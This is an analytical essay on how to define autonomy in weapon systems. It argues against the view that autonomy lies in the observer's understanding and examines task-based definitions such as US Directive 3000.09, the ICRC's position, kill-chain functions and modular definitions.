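On one view, "autonomous" is a word for machines whose workings the speaker doesn't understand, and a machine stops being autonomous for anyone who learns how it works. For example, an engineer who wrote the tracking software for a ship's gun can explain why the gun fired at one missile before another, while a sailor who has never read the software may say that the gun chose. The gun has the same internal states and rules whoever is watching, so nothing inside it explains why they describe it differently. This view would also explain why people who agree on all the engineering still disagree about the word.

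### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every machine does what its construction and its inputs make it do.
2. A person who knows the construction and the inputs can foresee the output, and calls the machine automated.
3. A person who lacks this knowledge sees what look like choices, and calls the machine autonomous.
4. The machine is the same in both cases.
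5. The difference between an automated and an autonomous machine therefore lies in the observer.

Among military writers, Haider and Catarrasi come close to this position. They hold that people often perceive highly automated systems as autonomous because the systems' behaviour seems unpredictable, when in fact the environment is unpredictable. Their example is a quadrocopter, a small helicopter with four rotors, that searches a collapsed building for survivors. Its programmers have told it what to do when it detects an obstacle or a person. In a virtual test building that never changes, it does the same thing every time, because its sensors receive the same inputs. Every real collapsed building is different, so the same instructions produce a different flight in each one, which an onlooker cannot predict without knowing where the obstacles are.

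The example fits all four premises, but Haider and Catarrasi do not draw the conclusion. They write that the quadrocopter appears autonomous "whereas, in fact, it is not", which implies that autonomy does not depend on how a machine appears. For them, it depends on whether the machine has a will of its own. A truly autonomous machine would be conscious and would determine its own courses of action beyond its original programming, and it might have infinitely many to choose from. These properties would make it unpredictable. But unpredictability alone does not show that a machine is autonomous, because it can have other causes, such as the unmapped pile of rubble in the quadrocopter's case.

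Scharre sees no clear boundaries between the degrees of complexity. In his talk to the CCW meeting, published by CNAS (2015), he made the more limited claim that people can disagree on how complex a machine has to be before it moves from automated to autonomous. He did not attribute the disagreement to how well each person understands the machine, and two engineers who understand a missile equally well could easily set the threshold at different points.

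The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, came to a similar view after meeting independent experts on robotics and artificial intelligence in June 2018. Its report, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), notes that civilian roboticists sometimes distinguish between automatic systems, which perform prescribed actions that don't respond to the environment, automated systems, which adjust their actions to feedback, and autonomous systems, which combine the feedback with their own analysis of the situation. But the ICRC sees "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems", and uses "autonomous" for both. It adds that the perception of autonomy keeps shifting, so that aircraft autopilots, once considered intelligent, are now considered merely automated.

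The autopilot supports this argument less than it appears to. Its label changed while its basic task stayed the same, but the ICRC attributes such changes to advances in technology, and most passengers probably understand autopilots no better than their grandparents did. People now compare an autopilot with a different range of machines, which suggests that the label depends on the speaker's time and expectations rather than on the speaker's understanding. The lack of a clear technical line also does not show that autonomy depends on the observer, just as the lack of a clear line between hills and mountains does not make their heights depend on who is looking.

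In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) explain how unpredictability can come from ignorance. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company on the market and sometimes has to break a tie between two companies. A person may fail to predict the purchase because they do not know the state of the market or the rule for ties. If the program breaks ties with an ordinary random-number function, they would also need to know when the function started, to the millisecond, which even the programmer is unlikely to know. The number it produces looks random, but it comes from a formula, and anyone who had the formula and the clock reading could calculate it.

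Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that such unpredictability comes from the limitations of users and observers. This supports the premises about knowledge and foresight, but they define autonomy differently, by when and how a machine's course of action is settled. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no human intervention, yet they do not want to call it autonomous, because its programmer determined every step when writing it. The share-buying program's course of action depends on data that arrive while it is running. They call a machine autonomous if its course of action depends on conditions in its environment at run time and needs no human decision then. Someone could understand both programs perfectly and still see this difference between them.

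### One machine at three levels

Floridi and Sanders (2004) make the philosophical version of the argument in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, and they are more careful about what the observer contributes. Their argument relies on levels of abstraction. Floridi defines a level of abstraction in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a stated range of values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A driver needs only one observable for a traffic light, its colour, with the values red, amber and green. Someone who builds traffic lights needs the wavelength as a number. Both descriptions are correct, and neither includes the height of the light above the road.

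An orderly system can look random to someone who observes only part of it. Floridi imagines watching a game of chess but seeing only the files, the columns that run from one player to the other. A rook that moves along its file seems to stand still, and a rook that moves sideways looks the same as a bishop. This observer cannot tell why some moves capture a piece and others do not. A second observer, who sees only the ranks that run across the board, has an equally incomplete record. When the two combine their records, they recover the whole game and it no longer looks random, although the players' moves have not changed.

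Floridi and Sanders define autonomy as the ability to change state without a stimulus, and they treat it as one of three criteria for being an agent. An agent must also be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing state, and adaptable, meaning it can change its transition rules. They hold that a system meets or fails these criteria only at a given level of abstraction.

Their extended example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which Menace may have to move, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and makes the matching move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads used in that game, and after a draw or a win,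 adds more beads of the same colours. Losing moves become rarer, and after enough games Menace practically stops losing.

| Level | What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board after each move | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole system | The games, the boxes and the instructions for working them | Yes | Yes | No |

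An observer of one game sees Menace's moves but cannot notice any improvement. Over a tournament the results improve, so the rule by which Menace moves appears to change, and Menace counts as an agent. An observer who can also open the boxes and read the instructions finds that the instructions never change. Only the numbers of beads do, and they are part of the machine's state. At the level of the whole system, Menace is therefore no longer an agent, although it plays exactly as before. Floridi says much the same of software that learns. To a customer who can only run the program, it appears to be an agent, but the code shows that it follows rules and is not adaptable.

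This is close to the argument from the user's understanding, but it doesn't support the conclusion about autonomy. Menace is autonomous at all three levels. To someone with access to the boxes and instructions, it is no longer adaptable, and so no longer an agent, but it is still autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, even if that person knows completely how it works.

Their criterion of autonomy can still depend on the level, because an observer may leave out the stimulus. If someone records whether the heating is on but not how warm the room is, a thermostat with two thresholds seems to switch the heating on and off without any cause. If the record includes the temperature, each change is seen to be a response to it. Similarly, Floridi says that a swinging pendulum appears autonomous to an observer who leaves out gravity and air resistance.

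But the pendulum also shows that more knowledge can make a thing seem more like an agent. According to Floridi, it becomes adaptable when the observer considers air resistance, and interactive when the observer also notices the whistling sound it makes. The fact that a pendulum can count as adaptable may be a reason to doubt the criteria. If we accept them, though, learning more about a machine does not always make it seem less like an agent.

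Choosing a level of abstraction does not require ignorance of the details it leaves out. Michie knew everything about his matchboxes and could still describe a tournament by its results alone. In a companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), Floridi and Sanders defend levels of abstraction as an epistemological method, which concerns how people analyse a system. Once somebody has stated the level, there is a correct answer to whether Menace is adaptable at that level. Their view makes agenthood relative to a description, as speed is relative to a frame of reference, and not to what someone happens to know.

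### Eight radar emitters

An invented example can show more exactly what different people know about a weapon. Suppose that a force launches a munition into an area with eight enemy radar emitters, and that the munition will strike one of them. An operator knows this and nothing else, so each emitter seems equally likely to be the target. Information theory measures this kind of uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

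*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

For *n* equally likely outcomes, this is log₂(*n*), so the operator faces log₂(8) = 3 bits. That is equivalent to three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of possible targets.

A second operator has a record of the signals that reached the munition's sensor but has never seen its program. This operator thinks the munition attacks either the first emitter it detects or the strongest one, and has no reason to favour either rule. The record shows that these were different radars, so two equally likely targets remain and the uncertainty is log₂(2) = 1 bit. An engineer who has both the code and the sensor record can work out the target, so the uncertainty is log₂(1) = 0 bits. If autonomy depends on what the user understands, the munition is autonomous for the two operators, perhaps less so for the second, and automated for the engineer.

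The comparison is not quite fair, because there is no sensor record until the munition has flown. Before the launch, the engineer may know that the program attacks the first emitter it detects, but the target still depends on when eight enemy crews switch on their radars. If she knows nothing about their plans, she also has 3 bits of uncertainty about the target. She can foresee it no better than the first operator, even though she understands every line of the code and he or she understands none. An operator who knows nothing about the program can also be certain of the target, if only one emitter is within the munition's reach and the munition is sure to find it.

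| Person | Knows the program's rule | Has the sensor record | Possible targets | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator before launch | No | No | 8 | 3 bits |
| Operator after the flight | No | Yes | 2 | 1 bit |
| Engineer before launch | Yes | No | 8 | 3 bits |
| Engineer after the flight | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 bits |
| Operator with only one emitter in reach | No | No | 1 | 0 bits |

The ICRC's distinction between narrow and broad predictability explains these results. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if a person knows how it works, and in the broad sense if the person knows what will result from using it. A landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense, because it goes off when anything above a certain weight presses on it, but highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC says the same of loitering weapons that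 hunt radars, such as the Harpy, and adds that their users do not know whether civilians are near the target.

Foreseeing what a machine will do requires knowing both how it works and what inputs it will receive, and in war the enemy supplies many of those inputs. The argument assumes that knowing how the machine works is enough. If autonomy meant a lack of foresight, a landmine would be autonomous even for its designer, who understands it completely, so autonomy would not depend on understanding.

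A defender should therefore choose the narrow sense and say that a machine is autonomous for people who don't know how it works. This is closer to how engineers talk. Haider and Catarrasi say their quadrocopter is not autonomous, even though nobody can predict its path through a ruined building, because they know how it responds to each obstacle. In the example, the relevant quantity would be the uncertainty that remains once a person has the sensor record, which is 1 bit for the operator and 0 for the engineer. But this version of the view leaves out the 3 bits of uncertainty that both of them face before launch. A commander about to send the munition over an inhabited area will worry more about those 3 bits than about the wording of the program.

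### Random devices and predictable weapons

If people saw autonomy wherever they failed to predict a machine, they would call a coin-tossing device autonomous, and nobody does. A defender might reply that a physicist with good enough instruments could predict how a coin will land, but that reply doesn't work for a device Johnson and Verdicchio describe. A half-mirror sends each photon, or particle of light, one of two ways, and the device produces a 0 or a 1 depending on which way sensors detect it went. According to quantum mechanics, nobody can predict the photon's path, so the designer has the same 1 bit of uncertainty as a stranger. The device contradicts the premise that construction and inputs determine everything a machine does, though adding "or chance" easily repairs that premise. It is a more serious problem for the third premise, because a person cannot foresee the output and still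 sees no choice in it.

The photon device has no purpose that its separate results serve. A defender of the view can add that people see autonomy when they know a machine's purpose but not how it will achieve it. Suppose that the area with the eight emitters contains 1,024 objects in all. A weapon that struck one of them at random would leave the operator with log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of uncertainty about the target. An operator who knows that the munition attacks radars has only 3 bits, so knowing its purpose removes 7. The remaining 3 bits look like choices about how to carry out that purpose. Knowing what the photon device is for removes none of the uncertainty about its results.

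The share-buying program fits this improved version well. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine connecting it to the photon device, so that it buys from one company on a 0 and from the other on a 1. The random result now looks like a decision because it is part of an orderly attempt to buy good shares. But the improvement weakens the view that the difference lies wholly in the observer. The operator saves 7 bits only because the munition really does attack radars and nothing else. Attributing the same purpose to a coin would not help an observer predict it.

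The opposite case is a weapon that everyone can predict. Suppose the eight radars transmit on a fixed timetable, and everyone knows the timetable, the munition's rule and its route. They can all work out that it will strike radar five. After the launch, the munition still searches, compares signals with its target profile and steers towards radar five without further help. Scharre told the CCW meeting that an autonomous weapon "need not be very intelligent", and he compared it with Deep Blue, the chess computer, which plays on its own without being self-aware. The ICRC agrees that a weapon of very simple design can be highly autonomous in its targeting. Lundgren and Wood point out that the widely used definition of autonomous weapons, as weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, covers transparent weapons as well as opaque ones.

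A good reply is that foresight does change who made the choice when a commander knows the munition will strike radar five and launches it for that reason. The commander has then chosen radar five, and the munition is just a complicated way of reaching it, much like an anti-radar missile that a pilot fires at a radar he has already picked out.

But the reply depends on more than what somebody knows. Suppose only an engineer at the factory has the timetable, while the commander sends the munition to attack whatever it finds. The engineer can predict the strike on radar five, but neither she nor the commander has chosen it. A person's foresight counts as a choice of target only if that person decides on the launch and uses what they foresee. Autonomy then depends on how the task is divided between people and the machine, and the commander's knowledge is one part of that division.

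Another difficulty with this view is that the user's ignorance often results from the machine working alone. The ICRC explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, takes over targeting functions that people would normally carry out. The user therefore does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack, a point the ICRC later included in its 2021 definition. Johnson and Verdicchio give a peaceful example, a robot that waters all the gardens in a neighbourhood. The owners don't need to watch it, so they don't, and when it is not in their garden they cannot say exactly where it is. They have lost track of the robot because it works without them, and it would be strange to treat their ignorance as the reason it works alone.

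Johnson and Verdicchio also describe two devices for watering a garden. One runs on a timer, so the owners have to switch it off after heavy rain and switch it on in a dry spell. The other measures the moisture in the soil and waters the garden when it is too dry. They consider the device with the sensor more autonomous because it needs less human intervention. Its owners may understand perfectly well how it works, but their understanding does not make it need more intervention.

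### Whose understanding counts

The people who build, use and review a weapon may know different things about it. An engineer knows the code but not the battlefield. An operator knows the controls and how the weapon has behaved in exercises. A commander may know where the enemy's radars are but little about the weapon's sensor. A legal reviewer, who judges whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully, has documents and test results but no particular battle to consider. If autonomy depends on what a person understands about the weapon, the same weapon can be automated for some of these people and autonomous for others, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to specify whose understanding matters.

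This view has to specify whose understanding counts, and none of the obvious answers works well. If a machine were autonomous whenever anybody failed to understand it, every machine would be autonomous, because a small child does not understand a lift. If only the best-informed person's understanding counted, hardly any machine would be autonomous, at least as long as engineers wrote all the rules themselves. Learned rules raise a separate problem, because even the engineers may be unable to read them. The actual operator seems a more sensible choice, but a navy could then turn its autonomous guns into automated ones by training the crews, and the guns would become autonomous again when new crews arrived. A manufacturer could also make an automated weapon autonomous by keeping its code secret, and a government could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons by improving the manual.

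There is a strong case for using the designer's view to decide who should answer for a machine's behaviour. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, distinguishes the level at which a user sees an artificial agent from the level at which its designer does. It considers agents that work from a table, and concludes that if an agent's table is unmodifiable, then at the designer's level the agent differs from a human agent and is not a moral agent, so the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. This seems right, and it is a reason not to let the customer's ignorance settle who is responsible, because a company could then reduce its responsibility by telling its customers less.

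During an attack, however, the designer is usually absent, so what the operator and commander know matters more. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) requires a design and an interface that let the operator understand why the system produced a specific outcome, but it does not think the operator has to understand the system at the level of its software. In the invented example, a display could meet this requirement by showing that the program chose emitter five because that emitter transmitted first.

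An explanation of this kind would not give a commander everything the law requires. The ICRC argues that commanders and operators will find it difficult to meet their legal obligations if they can't foresee the consequences of activating a weapon. To foresee them, they need to know about the surroundings, including where the civilians are, as well as about the weapon. Limiting the area and time in which the weapon operates can make the consequences easier to foresee, even if nobody learns anything new about the software. A reviewer with complete access to the code may still have only an estimate of how the weapon will perform, because no one can test a complex weapon with every possible input, or even know what share of the possible outputs the tests have covered.

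These people need different knowledge because they have different jobs. Lundgren and Wood, who want definitions built for a purpose, point to research holding that a good explanation of an AI system depends on who receives it and for what task. This gives little support to the observer view, because Lundgren and Wood also require neutrality, which rules out any definition of autonomy that makes it impossible to understand or predict a system sufficiently. A definition that required the user not to understand the system would fail this requirement. Every autonomous weapon would by definition be one that its user did not understand, which would be a strong argument against anyone using it. A weapon that selected its own targets in a way its crew understood well would not count as autonomous, however dangerous it was.

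A defender's best reply is to define the observer by role. A regulator can ask what a properly trained operator, with the information normally available at launch, would understand about the weapon or be able to foresee, rather than what a particular sailor knows. Courts do something similar when they judge a driver by what a reasonable person would have noticed. Many ordinary words also depend on a standard observer without being arbitrary. A sound is audible if a person with normal hearing can hear it, even if somebody in the room is deaf. Floridi's method leads to much the same advice, which is to choose a level that suits the purpose and state it openly.

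Fixing the observer in this way would keep a weapon's classification from changing with every new crew or manual. But it would also mean abandoning the argument's conclusion, because if the standard operator is always the same, differences between operators cannot explain why one weapon counts as autonomous and another does not. The munition in the example leaves this operator with 3 bits of uncertainty before launch, and a missile that homes on one known emitter leaves the same operator with none, so the difference has to come from the weapons and how forces use them.

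### The label and the property

The argument can support the weak claim that whether people call a machine autonomous varies with what they know about it. It can also support the strong claim that a machine's autonomy is only a matter of what people know about it.

The weak claim is plausible. The ICRC's remark about autopilots and Scharre's about complexity at least show that different people draw the line in different places. Whether a lack of understanding causes this difference is a psychological question, which experiments and accidents can help to answer but an argument from premises cannot. Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that the word may also influence what people believe. When people who are unfamiliar with computers hear that a machine has autonomy, they attribute to it something close to human freedom. Their ignorance then affects how they interpret the word "autonomous" after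 somebody else has applied it.

The strong claim does not follow from the weak one. If two people give the same machine different labels, something besides the machine must influence the labels, but the machine may influence them too. Two travellers can disagree about whether a suitcase is heavy because one of them is stronger, but the suitcase still has a mass, which explains why both find it heavier than a hat. A defender of the strong claim would have to show that machines have no property that affects judgments of autonomy in the way that mass affects judgments of heaviness.

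Autonomy might instead depend, for example, on whether the machine can change its own state without a prompt, or on whether it performs a task, such as selecting a target, that a person would otherwise perform. Neither changes when an engineer explains the program to the operator. The explanation can reduce the operator's uncertainty after the flight from 1 bit to 0, but it gives the operator no part in selecting the radar.

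A defender can reply that these candidates do not separate autonomous machines from automated ones very well. A landmine with a timer changes its state without a prompt, and even an ordinary landmine attacks without a further human decision. If "autonomous" has to mean something beyond "automated", the speaker's understanding may be a better guide to where people draw the line than any feature of the machine. This is the most defensible form of the view, but it leaves open how much the line matters. The ICRC treats "automated" and "autonomous" weapons as interchangeable in its legal analysis, partly because existing weapons that select and attack targets by themselves generally use simple, rule-based software.

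## The view that autonomy is a task done without a person

The ICRC can use "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably because it classifies weapons by which tasks they carry out without further human input once someone has activated them, not by how they do so. On this view, a landmine and a munition that recognizes targets through machine learning are equally autonomous in choosing what to attack. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in that task as long as its pilot chooses the targets, however advanced its software is.

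Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view. They attribute it to the US Department of Defense, the ICRC, and campaigners and scholars who criticize such weapons.

### The case for looking only at the task

It is easier to check who performed a task than to examine a machine's internal states or its user's understanding. An investigator checking whether a ship's gun selected its own target can find out which mode the gun was in, what controls the crew had and whether anyone approved the shot. Engineers may disagree about whether the gun's tracking computer is sophisticated enough to be called "autonomous" but still agree about whether anyone approved the shot.

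A definition by task also continues to apply as technology changes. As Lundgren and Wood point out, it covers purely mechanical weapons as well as those with the most advanced AI. Opinions of autopilots have changed, but an autopilot holding an aircraft level is doing that task in place of the pilot, just as it was decades ago.

The best argument for this view comes from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. A pilot who picks out a particular radar can see from a map that it stands next to a hospital, and hold fire. An officer who launches a munition to attack any radar in a region cannot do this for a radar she doesn't know about. She has to judge the whole region before the launch, and nobody checks the surroundings of the radar that the munition finds. This would be true even if the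 munition were very sophisticated or the officer had written its program herself.

Sophistication can affect how well a weapon selects targets, since a better sensor may mistake fewer ambulances for tanks, but whether a person or the weapon selects them is a separate question.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, this definition was widely used in the international debate, which had no agreed definition of its own. The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".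 Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator", but also that it defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the 2023 wording the most commonly cited definition.

The definition does not mention software, learning or understanding. It also covers weapons that an operator supervises, so a ship's gun in automatic mode is autonomous even though its crew can stop it. The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target, but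 the operator must decide which targets to attack.

The distinction therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, an operator can select either an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class, such as a model of tank, does not count. An officer who orders an attack on the four tanks at a crossroads has selected targets, but one who programs a weapon to attack any tank of that model has left the selection to the weapon. A Harpy launched at whatever radars it finds in a region is therefore autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, draws the distinction in much the same way, and its definition excludes even a loitering munition if it only waits for the right moment to attack a target that a person has already designated.

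The two definitions can overlap because one describes what a weapon can do and the other what people intend it to do. The missiles that lock on after launch, for example, can attack an aircraft that nobody selected, but the directive lists them as semi-autonomous because pilots rely on tactics to keep other targets out of the seeker's reach as far as possible. Read literally, the definitions could both cover such a missile, and only its intended use determines its category.

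This weakens the claim that the task is easy to check. A treaty inspector who took a captured missile apart could learn what its seeker responds to, but not what the pilot knew or which procedures the air force followed. The force that owns the weapon can check these things, and a court can do so after an attack if it obtains the records, but an enemy usually cannot.

The directive uses this definition to specify which weapons need an extra review. It does not ban any weapons, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, though many people inside and outside the department believed that it did. Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the forces can use it. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles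 with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update it within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. It adds that the directive has never before had a fixed schedule for revision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the directive, not completely rewriting it. Lundgren and Wood's 2026 draft still quotes the 2023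 definition.

### What the user does not know

In 2014 the ICRC described autonomous weapons by their critical functions, which are selecting a target and applying force to it. Its 2021 position keeps this idea and explains how the weapons work. After a person activates or launches the weapon, it triggers a strike itself, in response to what its sensors detect and based on a generalised target profile. The ICRC adds that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike.

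This last clause refers to the user's knowledge, which the definition had seemed to leave out. If the clause is a condition, a weapon counts as autonomous only when its user lacks this knowledge. If it is a consequence, the weapon is autonomous because of how it triggers a strike, and the user's lack of knowledge follows from that.

Treating the clause as a condition gives odd results. In the earlier example, the munition has only one radar in reach. An officer who knows this also knows what it will strike, so it would not be an autonomous weapon on this flight. It would become one if the enemy drove a second radar into the area while it was in the air, although it would search exactly as before. A soldier who lays a mine knows to the metre where it will explode, but not when or under whom. If the condition required the user to know neither the target, the time nor the place, it would exclude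 the mine, which Lundgren and Wood count among the weapons the standard view covers.

The user's ignorance of the target is not enough to make a weapon autonomous either. An artillery crew that shells a wood may not know which soldiers are in it, but a plain shell has no sensor and does not select targets. The munition differs from the shell in having a sensor and a target profile, which the ICRC describes before it mentions the user.

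It therefore makes more sense to read the clause as describing a usual consequence, with the case of the single radar as an exception. The user's ignorance still matters in law, since commanders must be able to foresee what an attack will do.

The American definitions also depend on what the user knows, though less explicitly. An operator cannot select a particular formation of tanks without knowing that it exists, so whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends partly on what the operator knows about the enemy. This is knowledge of the battlefield, whereas the observer view relies on an understanding of the machine.

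### Autonomy by function

Because a person may be in the loop for one function and out of it for another, Lundgren and Wood recommend stating which functions are autonomous. They suggest using a model that American forces call the kill chain. It divides an attack into six links:

1. Find: detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: establish where it is.
3. Track: follow it as it moves.
4. Target: decide to attack it, and with what.
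5. Engage: apply force to it.
6. Assess: check what the attack achieved.

In an invented example, the operator of an attack drone finds a lorry on the drone's video, locates it and decides to attack it. He marks the lorry on his screen, and the drone then follows it and steers into it by itself, even if the enemy jams the radio signal. Afterwards he sends another drone to look at the damage. The attack drone is autonomous in tracking and engaging and manual in the other four links. The table compares it with a ship's gun that waits for consent and with the Harpy.

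| Link | Attack drone | Ship's gun waiting for consent | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Fix | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Target | Person | Person | Machine |
| Engage | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Machine and crew | Person, by other means |

Both weapons are semi-autonomous under the directive because a person decides what to attack, even though the drone's operator performs four links and the gun's crew decides in only one. Which links a machine performs matters much more than how many. Lundgren and Wood similarly argue that a system that tracks a target a person has identified raises far fewer concerns than one that finds the target itself and then lets a person track it.

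The chain also shows how little a person may do while still selecting the target. Suppose one program finds vehicles in aerial images, another ranks them, and an officer approves a list of fifty in two minutes. Missiles then strike all fifty. Each missile is semi-autonomous if the officer's approval counts as selection, and the directive sets no minimum time for selection. The directive does require designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that requirement is not part of the definition.

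American forces may soon face such cases. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new text describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and future systems as AI initiating them while a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement doesn't address how much software does in the rest of the kill chain. CSIS would treat a whole kill chain as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition. Treating the chain as one system would at least prevent a force from dividing the work among several programs and then reporting that none was an autonomous weapon.

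### Autonomy as a relation

The legal scholar Tim McFarland, in *Factors Shaping the Legal Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Military Systems* (2015), treats autonomy as a relation of control between a person and a machine. On this view, a speaker who calls a missile autonomous has to specify whose control it is free from and in which task, just as a speaker who calls a town distant has to say from where.

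This account fits the chain well because each row of the table records who controls one function. It also explains why a ship's gun changes category when the crew switches off automatic mode, even though the gun's parts stay the same. Lundgren and Wood quote a related idea from the engineer Panos Antsaklis, who holds that a system is always autonomous with respect to certain goals and that every autonomous system is a control system.

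A relational account also considers people other than the operator. Nobody steers the Harpy once it is in the air, but whoever wrote its target profile has already limited what it can attack, and the officer who chose the region has limited where. In this sense they controlled part of the attack before it began. The account is useful to a court, which may want to examine the decisions of all these people, and it counters the impression that nobody controls an autonomous weapon.

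Unlike the American definition, the relational account allows for degrees of autonomy. A supervisor who can stop a ship's gun has some control over it, so on this account the gun is less autonomous than one that nobody can stop. Under the directive both are equally autonomous weapons, because neither needs further input, though the directive puts the supervised gun in a sub-category and may exempt it from review. The American definition gives a yes-or-no answer, which is easier to use in a rule.

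### The objection from breadth

The main objection to the task view is that it covers too much. Lundgren and Wood point out that landmines, anti-radar missiles and missile interceptors all count as autonomous weapons under the standard definition, although armies have had such weapons for decades. A general claim about autonomous weapons, such as that they are unpredictable or rely on AI, is therefore almost certainly false of some of them. Two people can also argue about "autonomous weapons" without realizing that one means learning machines and the other means interceptors.

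The American directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities. Mines fit its definition of an autonomous weapon, which is presumably why the department excluded them.

Some of Lundgren and Wood's other cases are less worrying. They argue that the definition could include combat dogs, the bats that American researchers hoped to equip with incendiary devices in the Second World War, and even human soldiers, if each soldier is a system within a larger military system. No official is likely to read it this way, and adding the word "machine" would remove the problem. Their stronger example is a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends each of them tailored propaganda. It could be said to select and engage targets, since soldiers use "engage" for many things besides shooting. The directive's exclusions would probably keep the chatbot out, but a treaty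 that borrowed only the definition would lose those exclusions.

A broad definition can be useful because it shows what mines have in common with newer weapons. A mine explodes under someone whom no person chose, and many people are troubled by newer weapons for the same reason. How broad a definition can acceptably be depends on the rule that uses it. A broad definition does little harm in a rule that only requires a review, particularly when the directive exempts most defensive systems from even that. But a ban with the same definition would require navies to give up the guns that protect their ships from missiles, and few states would sign it.

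### Adding terms to a base definition

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot* calls the American definition the natural starting point for a better one, and Lundgren and Wood start from it. They reject more demanding definitions as prejudicial, keep the broad one as a base, and add terms to it for particular purposes. Their base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation "without contemporaneous human input". "Machine-based" excludes the dogs and the soldiers. The condition about working properly means that a weapon still counts when it is broken, so nobody can use a fault to escape a rule.

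Lundgren and Wood call the added terms modules and use them to describe the weapon in more detail. The most important modules cover its level of autonomy, the functions in which it is autonomous, whether its makers designed it to be lethal, and whether it attacks people or objects. Others cover movement, swarming, explosive force, electronic warfare, cyber attacks and propaganda. Lundgren and Wood treat lethality with some caution because it depends on use as well as design, since a household hammer can kill and a bomb dropped on an empty bridge may kill nobody.

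The directive already works in roughly this way, though it does not use the word "module". It starts with a broad definition and then distinguishes weapons by whether they are supervised, whether they attack people or objects, and whether they are defending something. A large bureaucracy already uses this method to decide which weapons need a review, which is good evidence that it is practical.

Filling in Lundgren and Wood's template for the Harpy gives a definition like this:

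The weapon is a machine-based anti-materiel weapon with autonomy of level *n* in finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging. If it is working properly, it can perform these functions against radar transmitters after launch without human input at the time.

This is far more informative than "autonomous weapon". It excludes mines, which explode when a person or vehicle presses on them, and ships' guns, which shoot at missiles. It would also let a state accept a rule for weapons that search for radars without accepting the same rule for weapons that search for people.

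But it omits how large an area the munition searches and for how long, which a commander would want to know. According to *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021), the Harpy can loiter for up to two and a half hours, during which enemy crews can switch on radars that nobody knew about at launch. Lundgren and Wood do not claim their list is complete, so a module for area and duration could be added. The directive already requires weapons to finish their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator for more input.

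### What "level n" means

Lundgren and Wood recommend treating autonomy as a sliding scale from simple mechanical devices to full moral agents, and they leave it to whoever writes each definition to explain what its levels mean. Hepworth and colleagues report that the literature generally accepts a spectrum, but that there is no objective benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous. The law journal article places the Harpy somewhere between the upper tiers of autonomy because it usually has fixed objectives but can loiter.

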